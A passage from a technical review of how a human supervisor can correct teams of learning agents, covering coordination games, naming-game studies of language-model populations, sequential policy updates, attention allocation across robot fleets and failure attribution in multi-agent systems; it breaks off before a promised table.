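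Agent 1 must also learn from the moves the supervisor forces on it. If it ignores them, it returns to 0 on release, however long the hold was. After a long hold, agent 2 would keep picking 1 for about 20 steps before giving up, and agent 1 might rediscover 1 by chance in that time, but the supervisor couldn't count on it. If both agents discard every interrupted step, as El Mhamdi and colleagues propose, agent 2 never switches at all. A teammate with a fixed policy never switches either, and the team loses an extra 1 per round for as long as the hold lasts.

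The correction must be held for longer if agent 2 learns more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, agent 2 would take about 180 steps to switch. If the learning rate stayed the same but agent 2 made only one choice in 100 at random, it would try 1 about once in 200 steps. The learning and exploration rates usually both fall during training, so a correction that takes 24 steps early on may take hundreds later.

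A joint-action learner doesn't need to try 1 by chance, because it already knows the result of each combination. It switches once it expects agent 1 to pick 1 more than a third of the time. But if it bases that expectation on agent 1's whole history, the hold must last more than half as long as the convention has. That takes 51 rounds of 1 after 100 rounds at 0, and 501 after 1,000. Claus and Boutilier found the same inertia in their joint-action learners, and reported that basing beliefs on recent history showed promise in early experiments.

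The climbing game is much harder to correct in this way. Suppose the pair has settled on a1 and b1, worth 7, and the supervisor holds A at a0 to reach 11. If B is an independent learner with the same rates as before, two payoffs of −30 drive it away from b1. It then moves to b2, which now earns 0, because its estimate for b0 is still −30. It needs 13 chance trials of b0 before it switches, and it makes one about every 30 steps, so the hold lasts around 390 steps. During that time the team mostly earns 0 instead of 7, and it would then need almost 700 rounds at the better outcome to make up the loss. A joint-action learner that considers A's last ten moves would switch to b0 after eight steps of the hold.

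### Leading a teammate at a temporary loss

In *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009) calculated how one agent can lead another to a better outcome while losing the least payoff along the way. Their leader knows the payoffs and exactly how its teammate chooses. The teammate looks at the leader's last few actions, assumes the leader will keep choosing in the same proportions, and picks the best response.

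In their main example, the leader picks a row and the teammate picks a column.

| | Teammate picks b0 | Teammate picks b1 | Teammate picks b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader picks a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Leader picks a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Leader picks a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair starts at a0 and b0, earning 25, and could earn 40. If the teammate responds only to the leader's last action, the leader could jump straight to a2, and the team would earn 0 in the next round and 40 after that. The leader could instead go through a1, and the team would earn 10, then 33, then 40. Stone and colleagues add up the shortfall from 40 in each round, including the first. The total is 15 + 40 = 55 for the jump and 15 + 30 + 7 = 52 for the gradual route, so the gradual route is slightly better.

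A longer memory reverses this. If the teammate considers the last three actions, the leader must repeat each new action before the teammate responds. The jump now loses 95 in payoff, while the gradual route loses 96, with two rounds that pay 10 and three that pay 33. The paper gives 106 for the gradual route because its sum counts the first round's loss as 25 instead of 15. A supervisor would therefore need to know how many past actions a teammate considers to decide which action to hold an agent to and for how long.

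Randomness in the teammate's choices can change which outcome the leader should aim for. In a larger example, the leader aims for an outcome worth 100 if its teammate is reliable. If the teammate picks at random 40% of the time, the leader does better to aim for an outcome worth 99, because the other payoffs in that row are higher.

Stone and colleagues assume that the game lasts long enough to make up for the temporary loss. If the teammate never adapts, the leader's best choice is to stay at a0 and accept 25. A human supervisor is also unlikely to know a teammate's exact rule, and the researchers leave unknown teammates for future work.

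More teammates make leading harder. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) shows that a single leader may be unable to bring a larger team to the best joint action. The leader's best strategy is then to lead the team into the best repeating cycle of actions it can reach.

A three-agent version of the two-agent game shows one way this can happen. The cost is 0 if all three agents pick 1, 1 if all pick 0, and 2 otherwise. The team has settled on 0, and the supervisor holds agent 1 at 1. Neither of the other agents can now lower the cost by switching alone. If they are independent learners with the rates used earlier, they must both try 1 in the same round, which takes 400 rounds on average. With five agents, the average would be 160,000 rounds. But if the supervisor could hold all but one agent at 1, the last would face the same choice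 as agent 2 in the two-agent game.

### Conventions among language models

Changing a real convention rarely requires everyone to switch at once. In many groups, agents deal with one partner at a time, so a few agents that have switched can gradually lead the others to switch too. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each propose a name and score points if the names match.

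In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language-model agents play the game. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt included its last few interactions, usually five, but did not mention a wider group. In the basic version, 24 agents chose from ten letters as names, and the group settled on a single name with each of the four models tested. With three of the models, this happened within 15 rounds of 24 pairings each. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

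Agents formed habits very quickly. In a two-name version with Llama-3.1-70B, agents used the same name again 99.4% of the time after a successful first interaction and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. Even when individual agents had no initial preference, groups tended to settle on one particular name. Ashery and colleagues call that name the strong convention and the other the weak convention.

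To test how firmly a convention held, the researchers filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one name, then introduced committed agents that always proposed the other name. A committed agent behaves much like an agent that a supervisor holds to one action. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to convert the whole group.

| Model | Agents in group | To overturn the strong convention | To overturn the weak convention |
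|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Each figure comes from ten runs, or only three for Llama-3-70B, whose agents also had a shorter memory. The zero means the group abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents.

These results are mostly discouraging for a supervisor who controls one agent among 24 or more. One committed agent was enough in only one case, where the group was moving towards the name its model favoured anyway. In the other cases that required committed agents, the group needed between 5 and 16. With fewer than the critical number, the group settled into a mixed state in which the committed agents kept using their own name.

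Memory helps explain why one agent has so little influence. In a group of 24, another agent meets the held agent in only one of every 23 interactions. With a memory of five interactions, about 80% of the other agents at any moment have no record of meeting it. In a team of three, the held agent takes part in half of each teammate's interactions. A developer with three coding sessions may therefore have much more influence than these figures suggest, although nobody measured critical numbers in groups that small.

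Group size also affects which convention a supervisor is likely to face. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that early luck often decides the outcome in small groups, while large groups settle on the strong convention more predictably as they grow. With one pair of words, GPT-4o groups chose the strong convention in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in every run at the largest. A small team is therefore more likely to end up with a weak convention, which is usually easier to undo. In a large group, the supervisor would more often have to work against the model's own tendency.

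### Newer tests and objections

Two studies from 2026 confirm that the critical number varies greatly. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 10,000 agents using choice probabilities extracted from four models. When any agent could meet any other, the median share needed to overturn a strong convention ranged from 17% for GPT-4o to 44% for QwQ-32B. For weak conventions, it ranged from 0.2% for Llama-3.1-70B to 26% for Phi-4.

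The results also depended on where the committed agents were in the network. In a network where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, the median share needed was 3% if the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest. Even 3% of 10,000 agents is 300, far more than one person could keep committed.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a separate test on 12 small open models in groups of 24. For seven of them, he could estimate the share of committed agents needed to change the group's convention. Two changed with 20% and five needed 30% or more, so none fell in the 21% to 25% range found in an experiment with human groups. Two other models kept their convention even with 40% committed agents, the largest share he tried.

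Barrie and Törnberg questioned in 2025 whether the language models were really forming conventions, arguing that the results could equally come from models reproducing experiments described in their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered that the groups favoured certain names even when individual agents had no preference, and that small committed groups overturned established conventions. Memorised text about the naming game would not obviously predict which name a group prefers.

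Bin Tareaf found a different flaw in his own experiment. With six of his models, the agents seemed to agree almost at once, but they had all seen the names in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, most models still reached agreement but took longer. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so their results don't have this problem. For a supervisor, whether the behaviour recurs outside the game matters more than its origin, and the naming game tests only an arbitrary choice between equally good options.

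*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that committed agents may not win a group over. When 10% of the agents were stubborn, the group's average opinion moved by at most 0.15. In groups using one small model, the rate of agreement fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. These findings are compatible with the naming-game results, since 10% is below most of the critical shares found there, and the naming-game agents earned points for matching while the agents in this study were forming opinions. But they suggest that a supervisor who holds one agent to a fixed position may break up a working agreement without replacing it with a better one.

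All the naming-game studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, and the agents could not discuss their choices. A newer model that could ask a teammate why it had changed its choice might need far less persuasion to follow.

### After the hold ends

A supervisor usually wants to release the agent eventually, so the new convention has to survive without it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this by adding stubborn agents to a group and later removing them. Each ordinary agent saw the others' current opinions and chose between two options, with no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine models, the chance of choosing the first option followed the same curve closely:

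P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m runs from −1, when everyone supports the second option, to 1, when everyone supports the first. β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures the model's own preference. If β is large and h is small, a group can stay near either extreme. For example, with β at 2, the equation for a large group gives two stable outcomes when h is between −0.27 and 0.27. Outside that range, only the outcome the model prefers is stable.

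De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones that were choosing between two views on gender and sex classification. The majority switched views and kept the new one after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, 225 stubborn agents shifted a group of 50 ordinary ones, but the group returned to its original view once they had gone. A correction can therefore outlast the hold only if the new convention is stable by itself, as picking 1 is in the two-agent game. Otherwise, more pressure or a longer hold won't make the correction last.

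Timing matters even when the new convention is stable. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) modelled large groups choosing among three conventions. Where committed agents could bring about the change directly, they could often leave early because the group would finish it without them. This shortened their involvement in 66% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. But leaving too early let the third convention take over in 3% to 13% of cases.

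The same study found a counterpart to the gradual route of Stone and colleagues. In one example with Qwen2.5-7B, a committed group had to make up 17% of the population to replace one convention with another directly, but only 14% if it first unsettled the old convention by briefly promoting a third one, then switched to its target. Such opportunities existed in fewer than one in five transitions. In three of the four models, promoting the third convention for too long could also entrench it, leaving the group with a convention that nobody had wanted.

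## The order and length of turns

A supervisor who can't stay with one agent indefinitely has to decide when to move on and which agent to correct next. Almost all the evidence on these choices comes from algorithms that train agents one after another, so it applies to human supervisors only by analogy. In these algorithms, a turn is an update to one agent's policy while the other policies stay fixed. A human may use a turn to take over an agent or type it an instruction, and the other agents may keep learning meanwhile.

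### How one turn affects the next

Bertsekas's guarantee requires each agent to respond to its teammates' current behavior, including any changes made earlier in the round. An agent that learns from experience gets this information from records of the team at work, and every update makes the existing records less accurate. In *Order Matters*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects a round of updates.

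One solution is to record the team again after each update, but then each agent in a team of ten learns from only a tenth of the records. An earlier method, HAPPO, records the team once per round and uses those records to update all the agents in sequence. It guarantees that the team improves over the whole round but not with each update, so a later update can undo part of an earlier gain.

Wang and colleagues calculated how wrong an agent's estimate of its own improvement can be if it simply reuses the old records. For the i-th agent in the round, the limit on the error includes this term:

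2ε(α₁ + α₂ + … + αᵢ₋₁) / (1 − γ)

Each α measures how much one of the earlier agents changed its policy. ε is the largest amount by which any joint action can be better or worse than the team's usual behaviour, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The term doesn't include the i-th agent's own change, so the agent can't reduce this error by changing its policy less.

A developer can have the same problem after reading three coding sessions, noting one correction for each, and then delivering the notes one at a time. By the third note, the team has changed twice since the developer read the sessions. In the two-agent game, a supervisor who works from old notes can make the agents swap numbers, as they would if both changed at once.

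Wang and colleagues keep the old records but change how much they count. Suppose an earlier agent used to retreat half the time in some situation and now retreats one time in ten. If the records show it retreating, whatever followed now counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as much. After two such moves, the weight falls to 0.04. They cap the weight for a single move at 1, even if the move has become more likely, because very large weights would make the estimate unstable.

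This correction reduces the worst-case error. Suppose eight agents each change by the same small amount. Under HAPPO, each agent's estimate has to allow for changes in all eight, so the main error term adds up to 8 × 8 = 64 units. With the correction, each estimate has to allow only for the changes so far, including the agent's own, so the total is 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. Recording the team again after every update would reduce it to 8. The correction also introduces another error, which the researchers expect to shrink as the agents' estimates improve.

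Over nine StarCraft II maps, the new method won 96.9% of battles on average, compared with 81.9% for HAPPO. Most of HAPPO's deficit came from two difficult maps, and it averaged 92.6% on the other seven. Two methods that update all the agents at once averaged 88.7% and 90.5%, so updating agents one at a time helped only when the later updates accounted for the earlier ones.

The StarCraft agents shared one network, however, so an update for one agent also changed the others. The players in a simulated five-a-side football game were closer to a supervised team because each had its own network. There the new method averaged 9.0 goals and completed 67% of its passes, while HAPPO averaged 2.7 goals and completed 49%. In tests of the correction, Wang and colleagues found that their method did at least as well as one that recorded the team again after every update.

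### Which agent goes first

The simplest rotation schedule is a fixed cycle. A greedy rule starts with the agent whose actions currently make the biggest difference to the result, for better or worse. Wang and colleagues warn that a purely greedy order can make the team settle too early on a poor solution. Their semi-greedy rule picks the first agent at random and the second greedily, then keeps alternating among the agents still waiting. It performed best in every task where they compared the rules, though they don't report the margin in the main text.

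They also let later agents change more than earlier ones, because an early change affects every agent that follows. The limit for the k-th of n agents is

limit = ε [c + (1 − c) k/n]

where ε is now the basic limit and c is a setting between 0 and 1. With four agents, a basic limit of 0.2 and c at 0.5, the limits are 0.125, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.2. Adding this rule improved performance too. A human supervisor following both rules would start with an agent chosen at random, turn next to the most influential of the others, and leave any large corrections until later in the round.

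In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained teams of three language models one model at a time, and the order made almost no difference. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the teams scored 87.2% with a fixed order, 86.9% with the reverse order and 87.5% with a random order. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs of the same method.

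Two features of the experiment may explain this. All three agents started as copies of the same model, so it mattered little which went first. The software also recorded the team again before each update, so no agent had to rely on records from before its teammates changed.

Xie and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any order, but the size of the guaranteed improvement can depend on the order, as the final result did in the two-agent game. A supervisor with very different agents, such as a planner and two coders, shouldn't assume the order doesn't matter.

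### How long a turn should last

Turn length has received much less study. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, trained pairs of agents to land a simulated spacecraft. One agent controlled the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither could land it alone. The study was mainly about preparing agents to work with people, but it used staggered training as one of its comparison methods. One agent learned for 20,000 time steps while its partner's policy stayed fixed, and then they swapped roles.

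A turn of 20,000 steps contained about 85 landing attempts, or nearly seven minutes of game time, and the training budget allowed up to 250 turns. Simmons and colleagues argue that very short turns would bring back the moving target that staggering is meant to remove, because the random starting position of each attempt would have too much influence on what the agent learned. In very long turns, the agent would adapt completely to one frozen partner, forget other useful behaviour, and become brittle when that partner changed.

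Short turns are a problem because a few attempts give an unreliable measure of an agent's performance, as a rough calculation shows. A landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. Ignoring the other rewards, an agent that lands half the time averages zero, but its measured average will typically be off by about 50 points after four attempts and about 11 after 85. A supervisor who watches only one or two attempts after a correction may mistake good luck for improvement.

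Simmons and colleagues tested only the 20,000-step interval, so their results can't show where a turn becomes too short or too long. They report, without giving figures, that training both roles from scratch at the same time led to failures the agents never recovered from.

Swapping partners gives some idea of whether the agents became brittle. Main-engine agents from staggered training averaged 242.7 points with side-thruster agents trained the same way and 222.7 with partners trained by three other methods, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. But without results for a longer or shorter turn, it is unclear whether the choice of interval helped.

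An agent can also avoid depending on one frozen partner by training with many. In two of the other methods, the learning agent had a fixed partner chosen at random from a pool of 45 for each attempt. Averaged over all groups of test partners, the agents trained this way scored 251.7 and 244.4, compared with 227.7 for staggered training. They had learned to fly before the teamwork began, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

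The analogy with a human supervisor is weakest on turn length. In staggered training, the teammate does not learn during the active agent's turn, so a long turn risks the active agent adapting too closely to it. If the teammates keep learning, they may instead adapt too closely to the supervised agent, as Bob's car did to Adam's braking. A short turn can also end before the agent has fully learned the correction, as when the supervisor in the two-agent game released agent 1 too early.

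In Simmons and colleagues' method, each agent trained in its own copy of the game, so a change of turn never interrupted a landing attempt. A supervisor could easily do something similar by waiting for a natural break, such as the end of a test run, and seeing the result of the correction before moving on.

### Updating language models in turn

In the teams that *TeamTR* studies, the models take turns adding messages to a shared conversation. Training one model changes what it writes, and therefore what its teammates read. Xie and colleagues compare two ways of running a round of updates. In one, the team attempts a set of problems at the start of the round, and every update uses those attempts. In the other, the team makes fresh attempts before each update.

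In both cases, a limit δ restricts how far one update can change a model's policy. The limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The guarantee has this form:

improvement ≥ estimated gain − penalty − estimation error

With fresh attempts, each update adds a constant times √δ to the penalty, so the total for n agents is proportional to n√δ. With old attempts, each agent also adds a penalty for every update since the recording. The second agent has one extra penalty, the third two, and the last n − 1. The total is proportional to n(n + 1)/2 × √δ, with the same constant, and grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

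The table compares these penalties with the accuracy of teams built from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Both methods used the same total number of attempts per round.

| Agents | Penalty, old attempts (units of √δ) | Penalty, fresh attempts (units of √δ) | Accuracy, old attempts | Accuracy, fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 82.1% | 83.5% |
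| 3 | 6 | 3 | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 75.8% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 71.2% | 86.8% |
| 6 | 21 | 6 | 66.3% | 87.2% |
| 8 | 36 | 8 | 58.7% | 87.9% |

When the team trained on old attempts, every extra agent made it worse. The penalty is only a worst-case limit, so accuracy didn't have to follow it. But Xie and colleagues also measured how far estimates from old attempts differed from those based on fresh ones. The total difference grew roughly as n^1.94 when the team trained on old attempts and n^1.07 when it trained on fresh ones, close to the predicted n^2 and n.

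Reweighting the old attempts worked much less well than in the games that Wang and colleagues studied. On AIME 2024, three larger Qwen3-8B models scored 71.1% with uncorrected old attempts, 74.5% with reweighted ones and 88.1% with fresh ones. A message has many tokens, and small changes in the probability of each token can add up to a very large change in the probability of the whole message. Most of the weight then falls on a few attempts. By the last update in a team of five, 100 old attempts carried about as much information as four fresh ones.

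*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from an overlapping group, makes a stronger case for reweighting. It gives a similar guarantee, which also holds for any order and also assumes that each update uses attempts by the partly updated team. But in the paper's algorithm, the team makes new attempts only at the start of each round. The algorithm then reweights those attempts, capping each weight at 1 as Wang and colleagues' method does. The guarantee subtracts the resulting error from the improvement, so if the error is large, there may be no guaranteed improvement.

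The text and main table of *SAT* list different teams as scoring 86.3% on AIME 2024. In the table, it is a team of three Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters each. In the text, it is a team of three Llama models with 8 billion parameters each, and the Qwen3 team scored 70.3%. If the paper's upgrade results are correct, 70.3% must be the right score for the Qwen3 team, because replacing all three of its members later added 16.2 points, which would have taken a score of 86.3% above 100%.

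The upgraded team, three Qwen3-8B models, therefore scored about 86.5%, close to the 88.1% that the same kind of team reached with fresh attempts in *TeamTR*. The two teams had different training histories, but capped weights may make old attempts more useful than the 74.5% in *TeamTR* suggests. No independent group seems to have compared the two methods directly.

### When one member is replaced

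Replacing a team member is the most drastic correction a supervisor can make in a single turn. In *TeamTR*, Xie and colleagues trained a team of three Qwen2.5 models for 20 rounds, then replaced the smallest with the newer, much larger Qwen3-8B. The team's accuracy on AIME 2024 immediately fell by 18.3 points. After another 20 rounds of training, its accuracy was only 58.2%.

Much of the damage came from mismatched formats. The older models could start with a default system prompt that the newcomer didn't have, the newcomer could write out its reasoning in separate blocks, and the models formatted their requests to tools differently. Fixing these three mismatches reduced the initial drop to 6.2 points and raised the final accuracy to 76.8%. The researchers then trained the newcomer to imitate the old member's responses in 500 typical situations before it joined. This cut the drop to 2.9 points,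 and the team eventually reached 85.3%.

The improvement guarantee covers only the updates after a replacement, not the replacement itself. Still, these results suggest that a supervisor should first make sure a changed agent's output is in a form its teammates can use. It also helped to have the stronger new agent start by behaving like its weaker predecessor and then improve.

In *SAT*, Xie and colleagues replaced members of a team of three Qwen3-4B models, then continued training. The original team averaged 56.5 across two years of AIME problems and a set of detective puzzles. Replacing one member with a Llama model twice its size lowered the score to 55.9, while replacing one with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model raised it to 59.7. A larger member didn't always help, perhaps because models from different families work together less well.

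Replacing two members with Qwen3-8B models raised the score to 66.9. A team with the same three models trained from scratch scored 66.5, so keeping the remaining member's training did not lower the score. The paper's abstract describes such upgrades as possible without retraining the rest of the team, but the experiments don't test that claim because the whole team continued training after each replacement.

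### Looking again before the next correction

These results suggest that a supervisor should usually look at the team again after correcting one agent, before turning to the next. *TeamTR* tests how often this is necessary. When the team of three Qwen3-8B models made fresh attempts before every second update instead of before every update, its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 79.3%. This drop is about half as large as the drop from not refreshing the attempts at all during a round.

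Looking again with fresh attempts increased the text the models processed by only 11% and the time per update by only 12%. But agents write much faster than anyone can read, so a human supervisor may have to check only what the next agent will receive from the one just corrected. For example, after changing the server session's work, a developer could reread the planned correction for the test session and make sure it still fits the new server code. There is little reason to look again if the sessions are working on separate tasks.

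Limiting the size of each correction also helps. Without a limit, the team scored only 68.3% even with fresh attempts before each update, slightly worse than with old attempts and the usual limit. A limit ten times as loose as usual gave 75.1%, and one ten times as tight gave 82.5%, so corrections can also be too small. The limit applies to changes in a model's output probabilities, which can't easily be converted into the size of a typed instruction.

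The guarantee in *TeamTR* covers only teams in which one agent acts at a time. In a test where the agents also used tools, but still worked in sequence, fresh attempts raised the success rate from 45.6% to 52.9%. The guarantee doesn't cover parallel coding sessions, where agents keep changing files while the supervisor is reading, so even a recent observation may be out of date before the supervisor has corrected anyone. That makes a fresh look more valuable, but also harder to get without pausing the other agents.

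No published experiment seems to have rotated a live person among agents that keep learning from their own experience. In the closest study, by Mattson and colleagues, people took turns driving agents that the software retrained at intervals, but those agents learned only by copying the person. Simmons and colleagues plan a study in which 100 people will each play alongside four types of agent in random order. Those agents will have finished training before the study begins, so it won't show what happens when a supervisor returns to an agent that has kept learning.

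## Which agent the supervisor should look at

A fixed rotation gives every agent the same share of the supervisor's time, whether or not it needs help. The supervisor could instead spend more time where it helps most, but would first need to know how many agents one person can oversee and which of them needs help most.

### How many agents one person can serve

Robotics researchers took up this problem in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used that name for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes a simple estimate of it:

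fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. If neglect time is 60 seconds and interaction time is 20 seconds, the operator can help three other robots before the first needs help again. The operator can therefore manage four robots in total, and this number is called the fan-out.

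Even a short delay per robot can reduce the fan-out. If the operator also needs 5 seconds to work out what each robot is doing, a robot waits 80 seconds for its next turn in a team of four and 55 seconds in a team of three, so the fan-out falls to three.

For coding agents, the estimate depends on how much the supervisor reads. At the speeds Long and colleagues cite, a person needs almost seven minutes to read what an agent writes in one minute, which gives a fan-out of about 1.1. A developer who oversees three busy sessions must therefore leave most of their output unread. Agents that work alone for hours have a longer neglect time, but they also leave more to check, so the fan-out rises only if checking time grows more slowly than working time.

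Sycara and Lewis cite data in which performance per robot declines smoothly as the team grows, with no sudden drop at the fan-out limit. They suggest that an operator can spend longer on a robot in a quiet period and then leave it alone for longer when busy.

The bigger problem is that the formula treats neglect time as a property of one robot. Bob's car could have gone without attention for a long time if Adam had not been braking in front of it. Suppose that each correction has a probability k of making a teammate need one too. One problem then leads on average to this many corrections:

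1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If k is one half, each problem takes 40 seconds of attention instead of 20, so an operator who could serve four independent robots can serve only two. If k reaches 1, the corrections never end. The robots pushing a box together come close to this, because straightening one side always disturbs the other.

### Choosing from a queue

Robots that can detect their own problems can request help, and the operator can choose which request in the queue to handle. Sycara and Lewis found that these requests improved performance in experiments with simulated rescue robots. But operators who saw only one request at a time, in order of arrival, did worse than those who saw the whole queue. The order should have made no difference, because every failure took equally long to fix.

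In another experiment, repairs took different amounts of time, and one display directed operators to the shortest repair first. This rule gets robots working again sooner on average. If three repairs take 5, 20 and 60 seconds, robots are working again after an average of 38 seconds with the shortest first and 75 seconds with the longest first. Operators with the shortest-first display made fewer false identifications of victims than those who took requests in order of arrival. They also seemed to recover more failures, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Operators with the shortest-first display missed fewer victims than those who saw the whole queue.

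A long repair can be more urgent than a short one. Sycara and Lewis compare a vehicle that has rolled over with one struggling to get through a narrow gap. The overturned vehicle needs a lot of attention and is useless until it gets it, while the other needs little and can still explore. With coding agents, waiting does further harm if teammates build on the faulty work.

### When waiting helps

These rules assume that an agent does worse the longer it goes without attention. Sycara (2016) reports an exception in robot swarms, whose members coordinate through simple local rules. Delaying a command to a swarm may improve its performance, an effect called neglect benevolence.

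Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the idea of neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. They had people direct a swarm that was searching for targets, and found evidence that an operator may need to let the robots settle before giving a new command. The operators used this in two ways, which were equally successful. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best time to intervene.

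People are not naturally good at judging that time, but Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people could learn to come close to it. Displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement also helped.

The two-agent game shows how waiting could help a team of learners. If agent 1 is picking 1 and agent 2 is about to switch from 0 to match it, a supervisor who does nothing gets the best outcome, with both agents at 1. If the supervisor instead moved agent 1 to 0 at that moment, the two agents would just swap numbers.

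But if agent 1 is about to switch, waiting leaves both agents at 0, and that convention gets harder to undo the longer it lasts. So waiting is a good idea only when the team is already heading toward a good outcome. The proof by Nagavalli and colleagues concerns swarms that follow fixed rules, so a supervisor can't use it to judge when a team of learners is in that position.

### Ranking a fleet by need

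In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to share a few supervisors among many robots that learn from them. At each step, the software gives every robot a priority score and sends any free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. The supervisor stays for at least a set time. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

Their preferred rule sends the supervisor first to robots that are stuck, then to those most uncertain about what to do, then to those most likely to get stuck. To measure uncertainty, the software trains several networks on different parts of the data and compares the actions they output. Early in training, the rule leaves stuck robots where they are, because a supervisor's time is better spent on demonstrations that improve the policy.

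The researchers judged each rule by its return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

Here M is the number of supervisors and N is the number of robots. A rule scores well if the fleet achieves a lot with little human help, so the rule must also learn when to stop requesting help.

In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors (trained programs, not people), the preferred rule's return was up to 8.8 times that of simpler rules. The researchers then tested what the robots had learned by running them for another 10,000 steps, during which the supervisors only reset stuck robots. The table shows the number of successes.

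| Which robots got help during training | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Handling a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck robots only, for resets | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Robots chosen at random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertain robots, then stuck ones | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Robots that were uncertain or likely to fail, then stuck ones | not tested | not tested | 4,296 |
| Stuck, then uncertain, then at-risk robots | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

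The preferred rule led to the most successes during training on all three tasks. After training, however, robots that had received help at random did best with the cube, the hardest task, and were only slightly behind on the two-legged task. Robots therefore don't always learn more when the supervisor uses a careful ranking to choose which ones to help than when the choice is random.

In one test, a single supervisor had almost no time to teach 100 robots because they got stuck faster than the supervisor could reset them. Another test varied the minimum length of each visit. A minimum of five steps gave a higher return than a minimum of one step, which ended the help too early, or of 20 or more, which took up time that other robots needed.

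The advantage was small when two people supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks. Hoque and colleagues think uncertainty was a poor guide there because people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. A robot that learns from them becomes uncertain about which push to make, even though either would work.

In a team, an agent can also be certain and still need help. Two agents that have settled on 0 in the two-agent game are both certain of their choice, so a supervisor who helps the most uncertain agent would pass them over. This could not happen to Hoque and colleagues' robots because they worked independently. They also shared one policy, so helping one robot taught all of them. The researchers assumed that supervisors always understand the situation and can switch between robots without delay.

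The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) still trains one policy for several robots. Researchers working on teams of language models have instead studied the record of a failed task to work out which agent caused the failure.

### Finding the agent at fault

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call this failure attribution. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming that the later steps also adjust correctly. If a run has several decisive errors, they take the earliest. Write Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, and let τ(i, t) be the run τ after someone corrects agent i at step t. The task is then to find

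(i\*, t\*) = the earliest (i, t) for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent misread the table, leaving out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and including the film below it. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. A supervisor who looked only at the wrong answer would see the error three steps after it happened, and might suspect the agent that had retrieved the table.

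Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 agent teams. Three experts labelled the agent and step at fault in each failure. The best language-model method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time.

Later methods are much better, mainly because they trace how information moved between the agents. Deng and colleagues' method builds a graph showing which steps used the results of others, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents keep trying to solve the same problem without progress. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the handoffs between agents, so the model reads in detail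 only the steps that are likely to matter. The table gives each method's highest exact-step accuracy on the failures listed.

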